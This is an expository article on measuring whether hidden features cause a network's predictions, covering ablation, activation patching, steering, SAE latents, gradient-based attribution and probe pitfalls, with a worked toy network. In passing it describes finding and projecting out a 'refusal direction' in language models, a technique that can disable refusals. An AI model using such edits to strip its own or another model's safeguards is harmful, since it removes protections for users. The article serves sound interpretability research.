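# Measuring whether hidden features cause a neural network's predictions, and choosing the target

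## What a causal score of a hidden feature is made of

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into a prediction through a long series of simple calculations. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network, called weights, until it predicts well on a set of examples, but this doesn't produce an explanation of how the network works. Interpretability researchers try to find one, often by looking for hidden features. These are quantities that the network computes between input and output and that seem to represent something, such as that a sentence is about a woman or that a request is harmful.

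Finding a hidden feature in a network doesn't show that the network's prediction depends on it. The usual test is to change the feature while the network runs and measure how the output changes. The result is called a causal score. It depends on several decisions by the experimenter, so two careful researchers can get different scores for the same feature in the same network.

### From input to prediction

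A network does its work in layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple non-linear function. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, writes the step as

a⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(W a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b)

where W holds the weights, b the constants and σ is the non-linear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers in a⁽ˡ⁾ are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron.

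The last layer produces an unbounded score, called a logit, for each possible answer. To get probabilities, the network exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. With only two classes, a single logit z is enough. The probability of class 1 is then 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which exceeds one half exactly when z is above zero. Training uses a loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true answer, so a confident correct prediction has a loss near zero.

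A network small enough to work out by hand will serve as the example throughout. It has three hidden features, a, b and c, and one logit:

z = 4·max(a, b) + 2c − 1

It predicts class 1 when z > 0 and class 0 otherwise. (A ReLU layer can compute the maximum, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).) Two inputs will be enough for most purposes.

| | a | b | c | Logit z | Probability of class 1 | Predicted class | True label | Loss |
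|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0 | 1.31 |

The network is right about input 1 and wrong about input 2.

### What counts as a hidden feature

The toy network's features come with labels, but in a trained network researchers have to decide what to look at. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) lists four uses of the word "feature": single neurons, directions, the elements of a learned dictionary, and the nodes of a circuit, meaning a small part of the network that supposedly carries out some behaviour.

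Neurons are the obvious candidates because they are part of the network as built and an experimenter can go through them one by one. But *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) explains that a single neuron often responds to unrelated things. The same neuron might react to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, so that no short description fits it. A popular explanation is superposition, in which a layer of n neurons can hold many more than n concepts if each concept has its own direction in activation space and only a few are active at a time.

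A direction is a weighted sum of neurons, d = α·aᵢ + β·aⱼ + … , possibly with a constant added. The coefficients α and β are not part of the network. Someone has to find them, and there are infinitely many to choose from. One method is to train a classifier, known as a probe, to predict a concept from the activations. Another is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second and separately trained model that rewrites an activation vector a as a long list of latents φ(a), nearly all of them zero on any given input, and then rebuilds a from that list with a decoder ψ. Its training minimises

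‖a − ψ(φ(a))‖² + λ‖φ(a)‖₁

The first term grows with the reconstruction error and the second with the total activity of the latents. Neither term includes the original network's predictions. Joshi and colleagues add that quite different sets of latents can reach similar values of the objective. An SAE latent with a clear description is therefore a candidate for something the network uses, but showing that the network does use it requires separate evidence.

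Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also have units called attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. A model has few of them (144 in the smallest version of GPT-2), so testing every one takes little compute. But each head outputs a vector rather than a single number, and most heads seem to do more than one job.

### Seeing a feature and setting it

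Suppose some latent is active whenever a chatbot declines a request. This observation alone does not show that the latent causes the refusal. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. The first, association, concerns what seeing one thing implies about another, written P(y | x). For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. The second, intervention, concerns what happens when somebody acts, such as what sales will be if a shop doubles its price. This is written P(y | do(x)), where do(x) means that someone set the value of x, regardless of its usual causes. Old sales data cannot answer the pricing question, because earlier price rises happened under other market conditions and customers may react differently now. The third, the counterfactual, concerns how a case that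 has already happened would have turned out under different conditions. It is written P(yₓ | x′, y′), which could be the probability that Joe would earn y had he finished college, given that he had two years of college and earns y′.

All of this applies to networks with little effort, because the diagram of a network's computation is already a causal diagram. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair in language models, bases its analysis on this point. In a network, do(Z = z′) means replacing the value Z would have computed from its inputs with z′, then computing everything downstream as usual.

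Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the three levels. Let h be the model's internal representation at some layer, and let y record whether the model refuses.

At the level of association, we test whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, refusal is decodable from this layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer could be driving both h and y.

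Researchers intervene by replacing h with a chosen value h̃, then compare the resulting probability of refusal, p(y | do(h := h̃)), with the ordinary rate. A difference shows that intervening on h changes refusal under the test conditions, but not that h is *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will hold against new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

The counterfactual question is which change to h would have made the model refuse a particular prompt on which a jailbreak worked. An answer holds only for that run.

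Joshi and colleagues argue that most experiments that overwrite activations reach only the second level, because a proper counterfactual requires first inferring the unobserved circumstances behind the original run and then holding them fixed. This seems too strict for claims about a network's own activations. Nobody can go back and withhold a drug from a patient who has taken it, but an experimenter can rerun a model on the same input under any intervention, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, explains that in a small network with two hidden layers, nothing random remains once the input and the intervention are fixed. The only outside circumstance is the input, which the experimenter already has. (If a chatbot picks its words at random, the experimenter can store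 the random seed as well.) Joshi and colleagues' objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept such as harmfulness, because nobody has the equations that govern the concept.

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. They judged the claims largely by their verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates", so the figure reflects loose wording more than wrong results.

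Researchers want to know how large an intervention's effect is, since a bare yes or no is of little use. Bleher observes that intervening on individual neurons reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream, which only reproduces the network's wiring diagram.

### A short history of the scores

The first people to interpret networks could simply look. The 1986 paper that made the backpropagation training method popular, Mueller and colleagues recount, also inspected the weights and activations of small networks and worked out the rule that each neuron followed. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, proposed a number instead. They wanted to trim superfluous units from a network, so they asked how much worse it would do without each one:

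relevance of unit i = error without unit i − error with unit i

Computing this exactly takes a separate pass through the training data for each unit. As a shortcut, they imagined a gate on each unit, with 1 for open and 0 for closed, and used the slope of the error as the gate begins to close. The backward pass already used in training can compute these slopes for all units at once. Present-day attribution methods, which estimate effects from gradients, are closely related to this shortcut.

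In one of Mozer and Smolensky's small experiments, one input fully determined the answer and another had a correlation of 0.6 with it. Removing the first raised the error by 5.36. Removing the second made almost no difference, even though the network had given it a sizeable weight. In another experiment, one hidden unit handled a general rule and a second handled its only exception, so the network would still get 15 of 16 cases right without the second unit. When Mozer and Smolensky measured error by absolute differences, their shortcut for estimating the effect of removing a unit gave the rule unit a score of 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared differences, the exception unit scored slightly higher, 0.033 against 0.029. They attributed this to the squared error, which shrinks too fast on cases the network has already learned well.

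Thirty years later Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, applied the same idea to image classifiers by clamping one unit at a time to zero. They compared how much this increased the loss with how selectively the unit responded to one class of image, a property that had drawn much attention to individual units. The rank correlation was only 0.095 in a network for handwritten digits and −0.428 in one for small photographs, so in the second network the more selective units were, if anything, less important. A reply published within months, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), reported that some units matter a good deal for accuracy on particular classes, but that their advantage over random directions for overall accuracy was small.

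Vig and colleagues used a more elaborate design from medical statistics, causal mediation analysis. A drug may act on a disease directly, and it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which has its own effect. The aspirin is a mediator. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias in language models. After the prompt "The nurse said that", their example model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio is 13.1, so the total effect of the swap, as a proportional change, is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To see how much of this flows through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man". The change in the ratio is the neuron's indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word and held the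 neuron at its original value. In related tests on GPT-2 small, intervening on 10 well-chosen attention heads matched the effect of intervening on all 144. These scores use only the model's own probabilities, whereas Mozer and Smolensky measured error against the training labels.

Since about 2023, much of the work has moved from the network's own components to SAE latents, in the hope of finding units with clearer meanings. The interventions are similar. For example, researchers have ablated directions for typically female names and artificially activated one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

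### Four choices behind one number

Different as these experiments are, one formula covers most of them. Mueller and colleagues write the indirect effect of a feature z on an input x as

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here z₁ is the value the feature takes when left alone, z₂ is the value the experimenter replaces it with, and m is the quantity recorded. To compute a score, the experimenter must choose a feature, an intervention that supplies z₂, and a target, which is the variable whose change m records. The experimenter must also decide whether z is one feature or a set of features altered together, which the formula does not show. This choice matters because, as Bleher stresses, suppressing a group of neurons can have effects that suppressing its members separately does not reveal.

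Published scores are usually averages over many inputs, and sometimes over many interventions. Asiaee argues that an author should state the populations of inputs and interventions, since the score is a claim about them. In a test that swaps randomly chosen internal values between two runs, swapping each value with probability 0.1 measures how well an explanation holds up under mild disturbance. A probability of 0.5 disturbs the network far more, so the score measures something different even though its name is the same.

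The toy network shows the choices at work. Take the feature c on input 2, where c = 1 and z = 1. Ablate it, that is, remove its information, by setting it to zero:

z = 4·max(0, 0) + 2·0 − 1 = −1

Setting c alone to zero lowers the logit from 1 to −1, an indirect effect of 2, and switches the prediction from class 1 to class 0. The target here is the logit. If it were the true label, the same ablation would count as a repair, because class 0 is correct. Altering one feature at a time works for c but would mislead for a and b, because either can substitute for the other. Zero is an easy replacement value to choose for a feature that is either on or off, but most activations in a trained network vary continuously, and it is much less clear which value would remove the feature.

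## How a feature is altered: ablation, patching and steering

The methods for altering a feature differ mainly in where the new value comes from, and that choice can change the score a lot. Below, h(x) is a feature's value on input x, and h ← v means that the experimenter overwrites that value with v.

### Removing a feature

Zero ablation sets the feature h to zero, h ← 0, and needs no stored values. Mean ablation replaces h with its average over a reference set of inputs, h ← E[h(x′)], which the experimenter computes by first running the network on that set. Resample ablation replaces h with its value on one randomly drawn input, h ← h(x′), and the experimenter averages the effect over many draws.

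Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, added a method that holds the feature at whichever constant does the least harm on average:

h ← a*, where a* minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the network's ordinary output, M(x, a) is its output with the feature held at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson set a to the mean and then adjust it step by step using gradients.

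In all four methods, the new value does not depend on the current input, so the feature stops carrying information about it. The scores can still differ widely. Suppose the toy network's two inputs are equally common and make up the whole data set, and we ablate c. The last column of the table gives the average KL divergence, which is zero when the altered network produces the same probabilities as the original and grows as the probabilities differ more.

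| Ablation of c | New value | Logit on input 1 | Logit on input 2 | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | −1 | 0.231 |
| Resample | 0 or 1 | 3 or 5 | −1 or 1 | 0.129 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0.064 |
| Optimal | 0.90 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0.025 |

Zero ablation does about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, though both remove the same information. Li and Janson explain such gaps by distinguishing deletion, the loss of what the feature conveyed about the input, from spoofing, the harm from what the new value conveys instead. For example, c is off on input 1, and mean ablation switches it half on, which raises the logit from 3 to 4. No replacement that ignores the input can do less average damage than a*, because the damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constant replacements. Li and Janson therefore attribute any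 damage above this minimum to spoofing.

Under their definition, the optimal value in the toy network leaves c almost fully on, because the network is already so confident about input 1 that a further push there barely raises the loss. Ablating c on input 2 therefore lowers the logit by only 0.2, even though c was the only reason the network predicted class 1. Optimal ablation measures how much worse the network performs over a data set when a feature is held constant, so it can badly understate what the feature contributed on one particular input.

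Zero is hard to defend as a replacement value in trained networks. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. In their example, Mary and John go to a store and "John gave a drink to" someone, so the answer is "Mary". They point out that zero is arbitrary and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results, so they replaced outputs with their means. But a mean requires a reference set, and whatever is constant across that set survives the ablation. Averaging over their original sentences would have preserved the information that one name appears twice, which is most of the information needed to pick the right name, so they averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

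The choice of replacement value can change even the sign of a result. In an experiment posted to an online forum in 2026, zeroing one attention head in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, cut the activity of an SAE latent for repeated text by 57%. Setting the same head to its mean output raised the latent's activity by 7%. The experiment covered only one layer of one model and did not test resampling.

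Li and Janson made a much broader comparison, ablating attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers of ordinary neurons between attention layers) in GPT-2 small on the task Wang and colleagues had studied. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. If their account of spoofing is right, most of a typical zero-ablation score reflects the inserted value.

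The order of the components changed too. As a yardstick, Li and Janson used counterfactual ablation, which takes the new value from a matched sentence with different names. Its ranking of components had a correlation of 0.590 with the ranking from zero ablation, 0.825 with that from mean ablation and 0.907 with that from optimal ablation. (Replacement values also affect how whole circuits compare.)

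Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, report much more stable results from image classifiers. They multiplied a node's outgoing weights by a factor β, varied from about 0.01 to 0.5, and found that 98% to 100% of the important nodes were the same every time. This is less reassuring than it sounds because all their interventions weaken a node's signal towards zero, so they never compared replacing the signal with zero to replacing it with a mean. They also selected nodes by whether the effect was statistically significant, and halving a signal can pass that test as easily as removing it.

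### Patching between two inputs

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a second, deliberately chosen input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. In the first, the experimenter runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores its activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", as a baseline. The third repeats the corrupted prompt with one activation set to its stored clean value. If the model now answers "Paris", that activation carried enough information to restore the clean answer.

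The experimenter can also go the other way and insert a corrupted value into the clean run. With m as the recorded quantity, and counting a fall as negative, the two effects are

restoring: m(x_corrupt | do(h = h(x_clean))) − m(x_corrupt)

corrupting: m(x_clean | do(h = h(x_corrupt))) − m(x_clean)

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring a behaviour back, whereas corrupting it tests whether it is necessary to keep the behaviour. Take input 1 of the toy network as the clean input, with a = b = 1 and a logit of 3, and let the corrupted input have a = b = c = 0 and a logit of −1. Restoring a alone to 1 in the corrupted run raises the logit from −1 to 3. Corrupting a alone to 0 in the clean run changes nothing, since b is still 1. The measured effect of a is therefore 4 when it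 is restored and 0 when it is corrupted. If the network computed the minimum of a and b instead of the maximum, restoring a alone would do nothing, and corrupting it alone would lower the logit by 4.

Restoring a late activation also restores the effects of everything that fed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" forward, and a neuron in the next layer combines it with "Peace". Restoring only the head does not bring back "Prize", but restoring only the neuron does, because the neuron's clean value already includes the effect of the head's output.

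Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of the feature. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which restricts the change to chosen routes. They ran the model on the original sentence but passed a head's value from the altered sentence to a chosen receiver only along routes that bypass other attention heads. The layers after the receiver then computed as usual. With the output logits as the receiver, they found the heads in GPT-2 small that write the name directly into the answer.

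Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their example is a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running total:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. Giving each occurrence its own copy produces

G(x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

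To alter only the path that runs through f₀ and then f₁, the experimenter changes only the copy x₃. For example, suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(y) = ReLU(y − 2), with an original input of 1 and an alternative input of 0. The original output is 4. Patching f₀ everywhere lowers the output to 1, patching it only on its way into f₁ lowers the output to 3, and patching only its direct contribution lowers the output to 2. Of the total drop of 3, 1 comes through f₁ and 2 comes directly from f₀.

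### Editing directions and SAE latents

A direction runs across many neurons, so the edit has to change all of them in the right proportions. Let x now be the activation vector and r a direction of length one. In work on refusal, researchers often obtain r by subtracting the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on prompts that the model should decline, then rescaling. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the two standard edits:

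removal: x ← x − (x·r)r

steering: x ← x + αr

The dot product x·r measures how far the activation x extends along r. With x = (5, 0) and r = (0.6, 0.8), the product is 3. Removing the component along r gives (3.2, −2.4), and steering x with α = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6).

Removing a direction by projection is a zero ablation of that direction, and it has the same weakness. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) explains that the projection removes all linearly accessible information about the concept, but the resulting activation may not be meaningful. The model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced nonsense after such an edit. The equivalent of mean ablation is x ← x − ((x − μ)·r)r, where μ is the average activation. This sets the component along r to its average. Li and Janson use such an edit in one of their experiments.

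Steering adds the same multiple, α, of a feature's direction to the model's activations whether or not the feature was active, and the experimenter chooses α. If a large α makes a model refuse a request for a cake recipe, the direction can cause refusals, but this doesn't show that the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. Removing the direction tests that more directly.

SAE latents need an extra step, because the network itself contains no such quantities. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write the activation as

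x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

where fᵢ is the activity of latent i, vᵢ is the direction that the decoder assigns to it, b is a constant and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. To intervene on latent j, the experimenter encodes x, changes fⱼ to a new value fⱼ′, decodes, and adds ε back. Everything but the one latent cancels, which leaves

x ← x + (fⱼ′ − fⱼ)vⱼ

Zero ablation therefore subtracts fⱼvⱼ, and mean ablation adds (f̄ⱼ − fⱼ)vⱼ, where f̄ⱼ is the latent's average activity. Steering simply adds αvⱼ.

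Keeping ε ensures that an edit that changes nothing (fⱼ′ = fⱼ) leaves the network's output unchanged. If the experimenter passed on only the reconstruction, even this edit would alter the output, and the latent's score would include the effect of the autoencoder's errors. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds, severely disrupted the models.

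### Activations outside the normal range

Training fits a network's later layers to the activations its earlier layers produce. An attention head may never output zero on real text, so zeroing it may make the network behave erratically for reasons that have little to do with the head's function. The usual remedy is to patch in values from real inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching partly for this reason and partly because it allows more precise experiments.

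The precision also limits what a patching score means. Patching between Heimersheim and Nanda's example prompts, "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", finds components that respond to which person is named. A component representing the fact that the answer must be a country has much the same value in both runs, so patching it has little effect, even if the model could not answer without it. The choice of prompts therefore determines what the experiment can detect. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" locates where the model handles the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation locates where it handles the language.

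Patching results also depend on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt. Zhang and Nanda either replaced a name with a similar one or added random noise to the numbers that represent the name, and compared the results. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the highest patching effects were two to five times as large with noise as with replacement. In GPT-2 small, a head that normally helps by detecting a repeated name appeared harmful under noise, because the noise had mostly destroyed its attention pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing names but do not regard all results from noise as illusory.

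Patching can combine individually realistic values into an unrealistic state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this geometrically in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc of radius R, and that one input gives (R, 0) and another gives (0, R). Patching the first neuron's value from the first input into the run on the second input gives (R, R), which is √2·R from the centre and therefore outside the disc. With enough patches, this happens for any region of normal activations except a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

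In the toy network, neither input has both a and c on, but patching c from input 2 into input 1 turns both on. If the network also contained a unit ReLU(a + c − 1), that unit would output zero on both real inputs but be active in the patched run, and its effect would wrongly count towards the score of c. Grant and colleagues call this kind of departure pernicious because it activates a hidden pathway. Other departures are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute.

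Some researchers check how unusual their edited activations are. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that, after steering, patching and added noise, activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. These differences are close to the variation between ordinary runs, so gross disruption is unlikely to explain the results.

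A successful intervention can depend on a hidden pathway, as Liu and Chen (2026) showed in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They added units to four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could activate when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their usual range. They switched the units off to find which successful interventions depended on them, then tried to identify these false successes by their distance from normal activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on a pronoun task, so the false successes tended to be closer to normal by these measures than the genuine ones.

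Liu and Chen had more success with a test that held later neurons within their normal ranges and measured how much of the intervention's effect disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when a planted pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of values was abnormal. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on one task, for a method that searches for an effective direction but is not allowed to use the genuine one. On this evidence, ordinary patches seem fairly safe, but directions found by optimisation need to be checked for reliance on out-of-range neurons.

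### Estimating effects from gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for each feature on each input. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, the words or word fragments that a model reads. Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate, the size of the edit times the gradient:

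effect ≈ (h_new − h_old) · ∂m/∂h, with the gradient taken at h_old

Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every feature at once. The idea is similar to Mozer and Smolensky's 1988 shortcut. In the toy network, the edit to c on input 2 is −1 and the slope is 2. The estimate is exact in this case because the logit is linear in c.

The estimate fails when the response has saturated, so that the curve is flat at the starting point but not further along. Kramár and colleagues found this problem in attention. The weight that a head puts on a token depends on a match score s between two vectors, a query and a key. If only that token's score varies, the weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), up to a constant shift in s. Suppose s is 5 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one, and the readout is the weight itself. The weight falls from 0.993 to 0.269, a change of −0.724. But the slope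 at s = 5 is only 0.0066, and multiplying it by the edit of −6 gives an estimate of −0.040, which would make an important key look almost irrelevant.

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Exact patching | −0.724 |
| Attribution patching | −0.040 |
| With one second-order correction | −0.158 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | −0.778 |
| AtP* | −0.724 |

Integrated gradients averages the slope over N points between the old and new values:

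effect ≈ (h_new − h_old) · (1/N) Σₖ ∂m/∂h, with the gradient taken at h_old + (k/N)(h_new − h_old), for k = 1, …, N

With ten points, the estimate is within 8% of the true change. This takes more compute, partly because features in successive layers need separate passes.

Kramár and colleagues propose AtP*, which for queries and keys recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after that. This adds less compute than two forward passes. The result is exact in the example because the readout is the attention weight itself, but in a real model the later layers still introduce error.

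AtP* also addresses cancellation. A feature may raise the readout by 5 directly and lower it by 4 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient puts the indirect effect at −4.9, the estimated total is 0.1, and the feature is missed. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each of the L layers, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time. The cancellation breaks when the blocked layer is one that carries the offsetting effect. The final score is the sum of the absolute values of the resulting estimates, divided by L − 1.

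Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the curvature of the network's response. For an edit δ,

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H holds the second derivatives of the readout. They calculate the first term with one extra backward pass and add it to the estimate. They also divide its size by that of the original estimate to get a reliability score, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. In the attention example the score is about 3, a clear warning, yet the correction itself recovers little, because a single curvature measured on the flat part of the curve misses the steep part. Zhang and Wang split large edits into several steps for such cases.

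They also found almost no correlation (0.04) between the curvature of a neuron's own activation function and the curvature of the whole network's response, and they criticise AtP* as a local fix. But they measured this in ordinary neurons, and AtP* recomputes attention, where Kramár and colleagues saw many of the worst misses, so both results can be right.

In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) noticed that on a single prompt, attribution patching's errors for many components share a sign. They measured a small sample of neurons exactly and shifted the estimates for all the others by the sample's median error. On Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on exactly measuring the neurons with the largest estimates.

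For single SAE latents, the simple gradient estimate is often good enough for screening. Marks and colleagues found it accurate except in the earliest layers, where it was too low and integrated gradients did better. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested it on four combinations of model and autoencoder and found that it predicted the right sign for 91% to 97% of the ablations that had any effect. Kramár and colleagues suggest ranking all features by the estimate and then patching the top ones to measure their effects exactly. This removes features whose effects the estimate overstates, but it misses important features that rank low because saturation or cancellation made their estimates too small.

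## Why features that track the output need not drive it

An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand latents, so researchers usually start with a shortlist. They run the model on many ordinary inputs, record how active each latent is, and look for latents whose activity varies with the behaviour they want to explain. They then ablate or steer the latents at the top of the list. Because the shortlist comes from observing the network, a latent's high rank on it can be a poor guide to what happens when researchers intervene on that latent.

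### What a discovery score estimates

Most shortlists rely on one of three scores. Let h be a feature's activity and Y the behaviour, such as the log-probability of an answer. The correlation measures how closely the two move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The class-mean difference is the feature's average activity when the behaviour is present minus its average when the behaviour is absent. The probe coefficient is the slope of the straight line that best predicts Y from h:

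β = cov(h, Y) / var(h)

For a single feature, the correlation, slope and class-mean difference are rescaled versions of the same covariance. The slope is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of Y and divided by that of h. If Y is 0 or 1, the class-mean difference is cov(h, Y)/(π(1 − π)), where π is the share of inputs with the behaviour. The scores can rank features differently because the rescaling varies between features, but they all measure how Y differs between inputs on which h happens to differ.

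In the toy network, correlation and slope both give the wrong sign for the effect of feature c. Feature c is off on input 1, where the logit is 3, and on for input 2, where the logit is 1. Across the two inputs, c has a correlation of −1 with the logit and a slope of −2, yet raising c by 1 always adds 2 to the logit. The signs are wrong because a and b are on exactly when c is off, and they add more to the logit than c does. Feature a has a correlation of 1 with the logit, but ablating it alone doesn't change the logit on either input.

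Researchers have known for years that a probe can find information the network does not use. In 2021 Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe has found and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Their main finding, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) recount in *Decodability is Not Causality*, was that a probe's performance need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. Later work added that the removal should be complete and leave unrelated information alone. Guo and colleagues worked out what the gap between what a probe finds and what the network uses consists of when the probe is linear.

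### Why activations and outputs cannot settle the effect

Guo and colleagues begin by defining the quantity that a shortlist should predict:

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]

H is the list of activations at the chosen layer, at every token position except the first. F(H) is the output that the rest of the network computes from H, and Δ(H) is the experimenter's edit to H. The attribution-patching estimate for one prompt is the edit multiplied by the gradient ∇F(H), and E averages this estimate over prompts. The edit is the same for every prompt in steering but varies between prompts in ablation.

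Suppose we have recorded two prompts, with activations (0, 0) and (1, 0) and outputs 0 and 1. The function F(x) = x₁ + t·x₂ fits these data for any number t, since x₂ was zero both times. If we steer by adding (0, 1) to the activations, the output changes by t, but every correlation and probe coefficient computed from the two prompts is the same whatever t is.

The same holds in general. The differences between activations on natural inputs span a subspace V. If the average edit has a component outside V, we can add to F a function that is zero at every observed activation but slopes along that component. This leaves the data unchanged but can give α any value, positive or negative. A more elaborate statistic would not help, because it would use the same data. Assuming that the network is linear would not help either, because every function in the two-prompt example is already linear.

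With n prompts, the observed activations vary along at most n − 1 independent directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of eleven or fewer, in layers with 768 to 4,096 dimensions at each position. For the median latent, more than 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside the observed directions. Larger groups would lower this figure, so it reflects their design more than SAE research in general. But covering every direction would take more prompts than the layer has dimensions, even at a single token position.

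Researchers can still measure the effect despite this result, because they have the network's weights as well as recordings of its behaviour. A backward pass computes the gradient, which determines α for the prompts they are studying.

### Three sources of disagreement

Once we know the gradient, we can say exactly why a probe gets the effect wrong. A probe reads some score q from the activations, such as the activation's component along a latent's direction, and fits a slope β. The change it predicts for an edit, called the probe-implied change ρ(Δ), is β times the edit's average effect on q.

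Let ū be the average edit and γ the average gradient. When q is higher on natural inputs, many other activations tend to be different too. The vector v is the pattern of changes across all activations that normally accompanies the edit's change in q:

v = (average change in q) · cov(H, q) / var(q)

The gap between the probe and the intervention is then

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + o − e

with

s = ρ(Δ) − vᵀγ

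o = (v − ū)ᵀγ

e = E[(Δ(H) − ū)ᵀ(∇F(H) − γ)]

The identity is exact and takes little algebra to check, because e equals α(Δ) − ūᵀγ and everything else cancels.

The Stein residual, s, comes from curvature in the network's response. The probe fits one straight line across prompts, whereas the gradient measures the slope at each prompt. The two agree if the response is linear or the activations follow a normal distribution.

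The omitted-variable term, o, arises because the probe's estimate for q includes the effects of everything that usually changes alongside q. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with two activations that are always equal, H = (X, X), and an output that depends only on the second, F(x) = x₂. The output rises by 1 whenever the first activation does, so a probe on that activation gives ρ = 1. The steering edit (1, 0) raises only the first activation, so the output does not change. Here v = (1, 1), ū = (1, 0) and γ = (0, 1), so o = (0, 1)ᵀ(0, 1) = 1, while s and e are zero. Omitted variables also explain the wrong sign for c in the toy network. From input 1 to input 2, c rises by 1 while a and b fall by 1. The fall in a and b lowers the logit by 4, so c's true effect of +2 appears as −2.

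The edit-gradient covariance, e, is zero for steering but can be large for ablation. Ablating a rarely active latent makes a large edit on a few prompts and none on the rest. If the network is also unusually sensitive on those few prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average sensitivity understates the effect of ablation.

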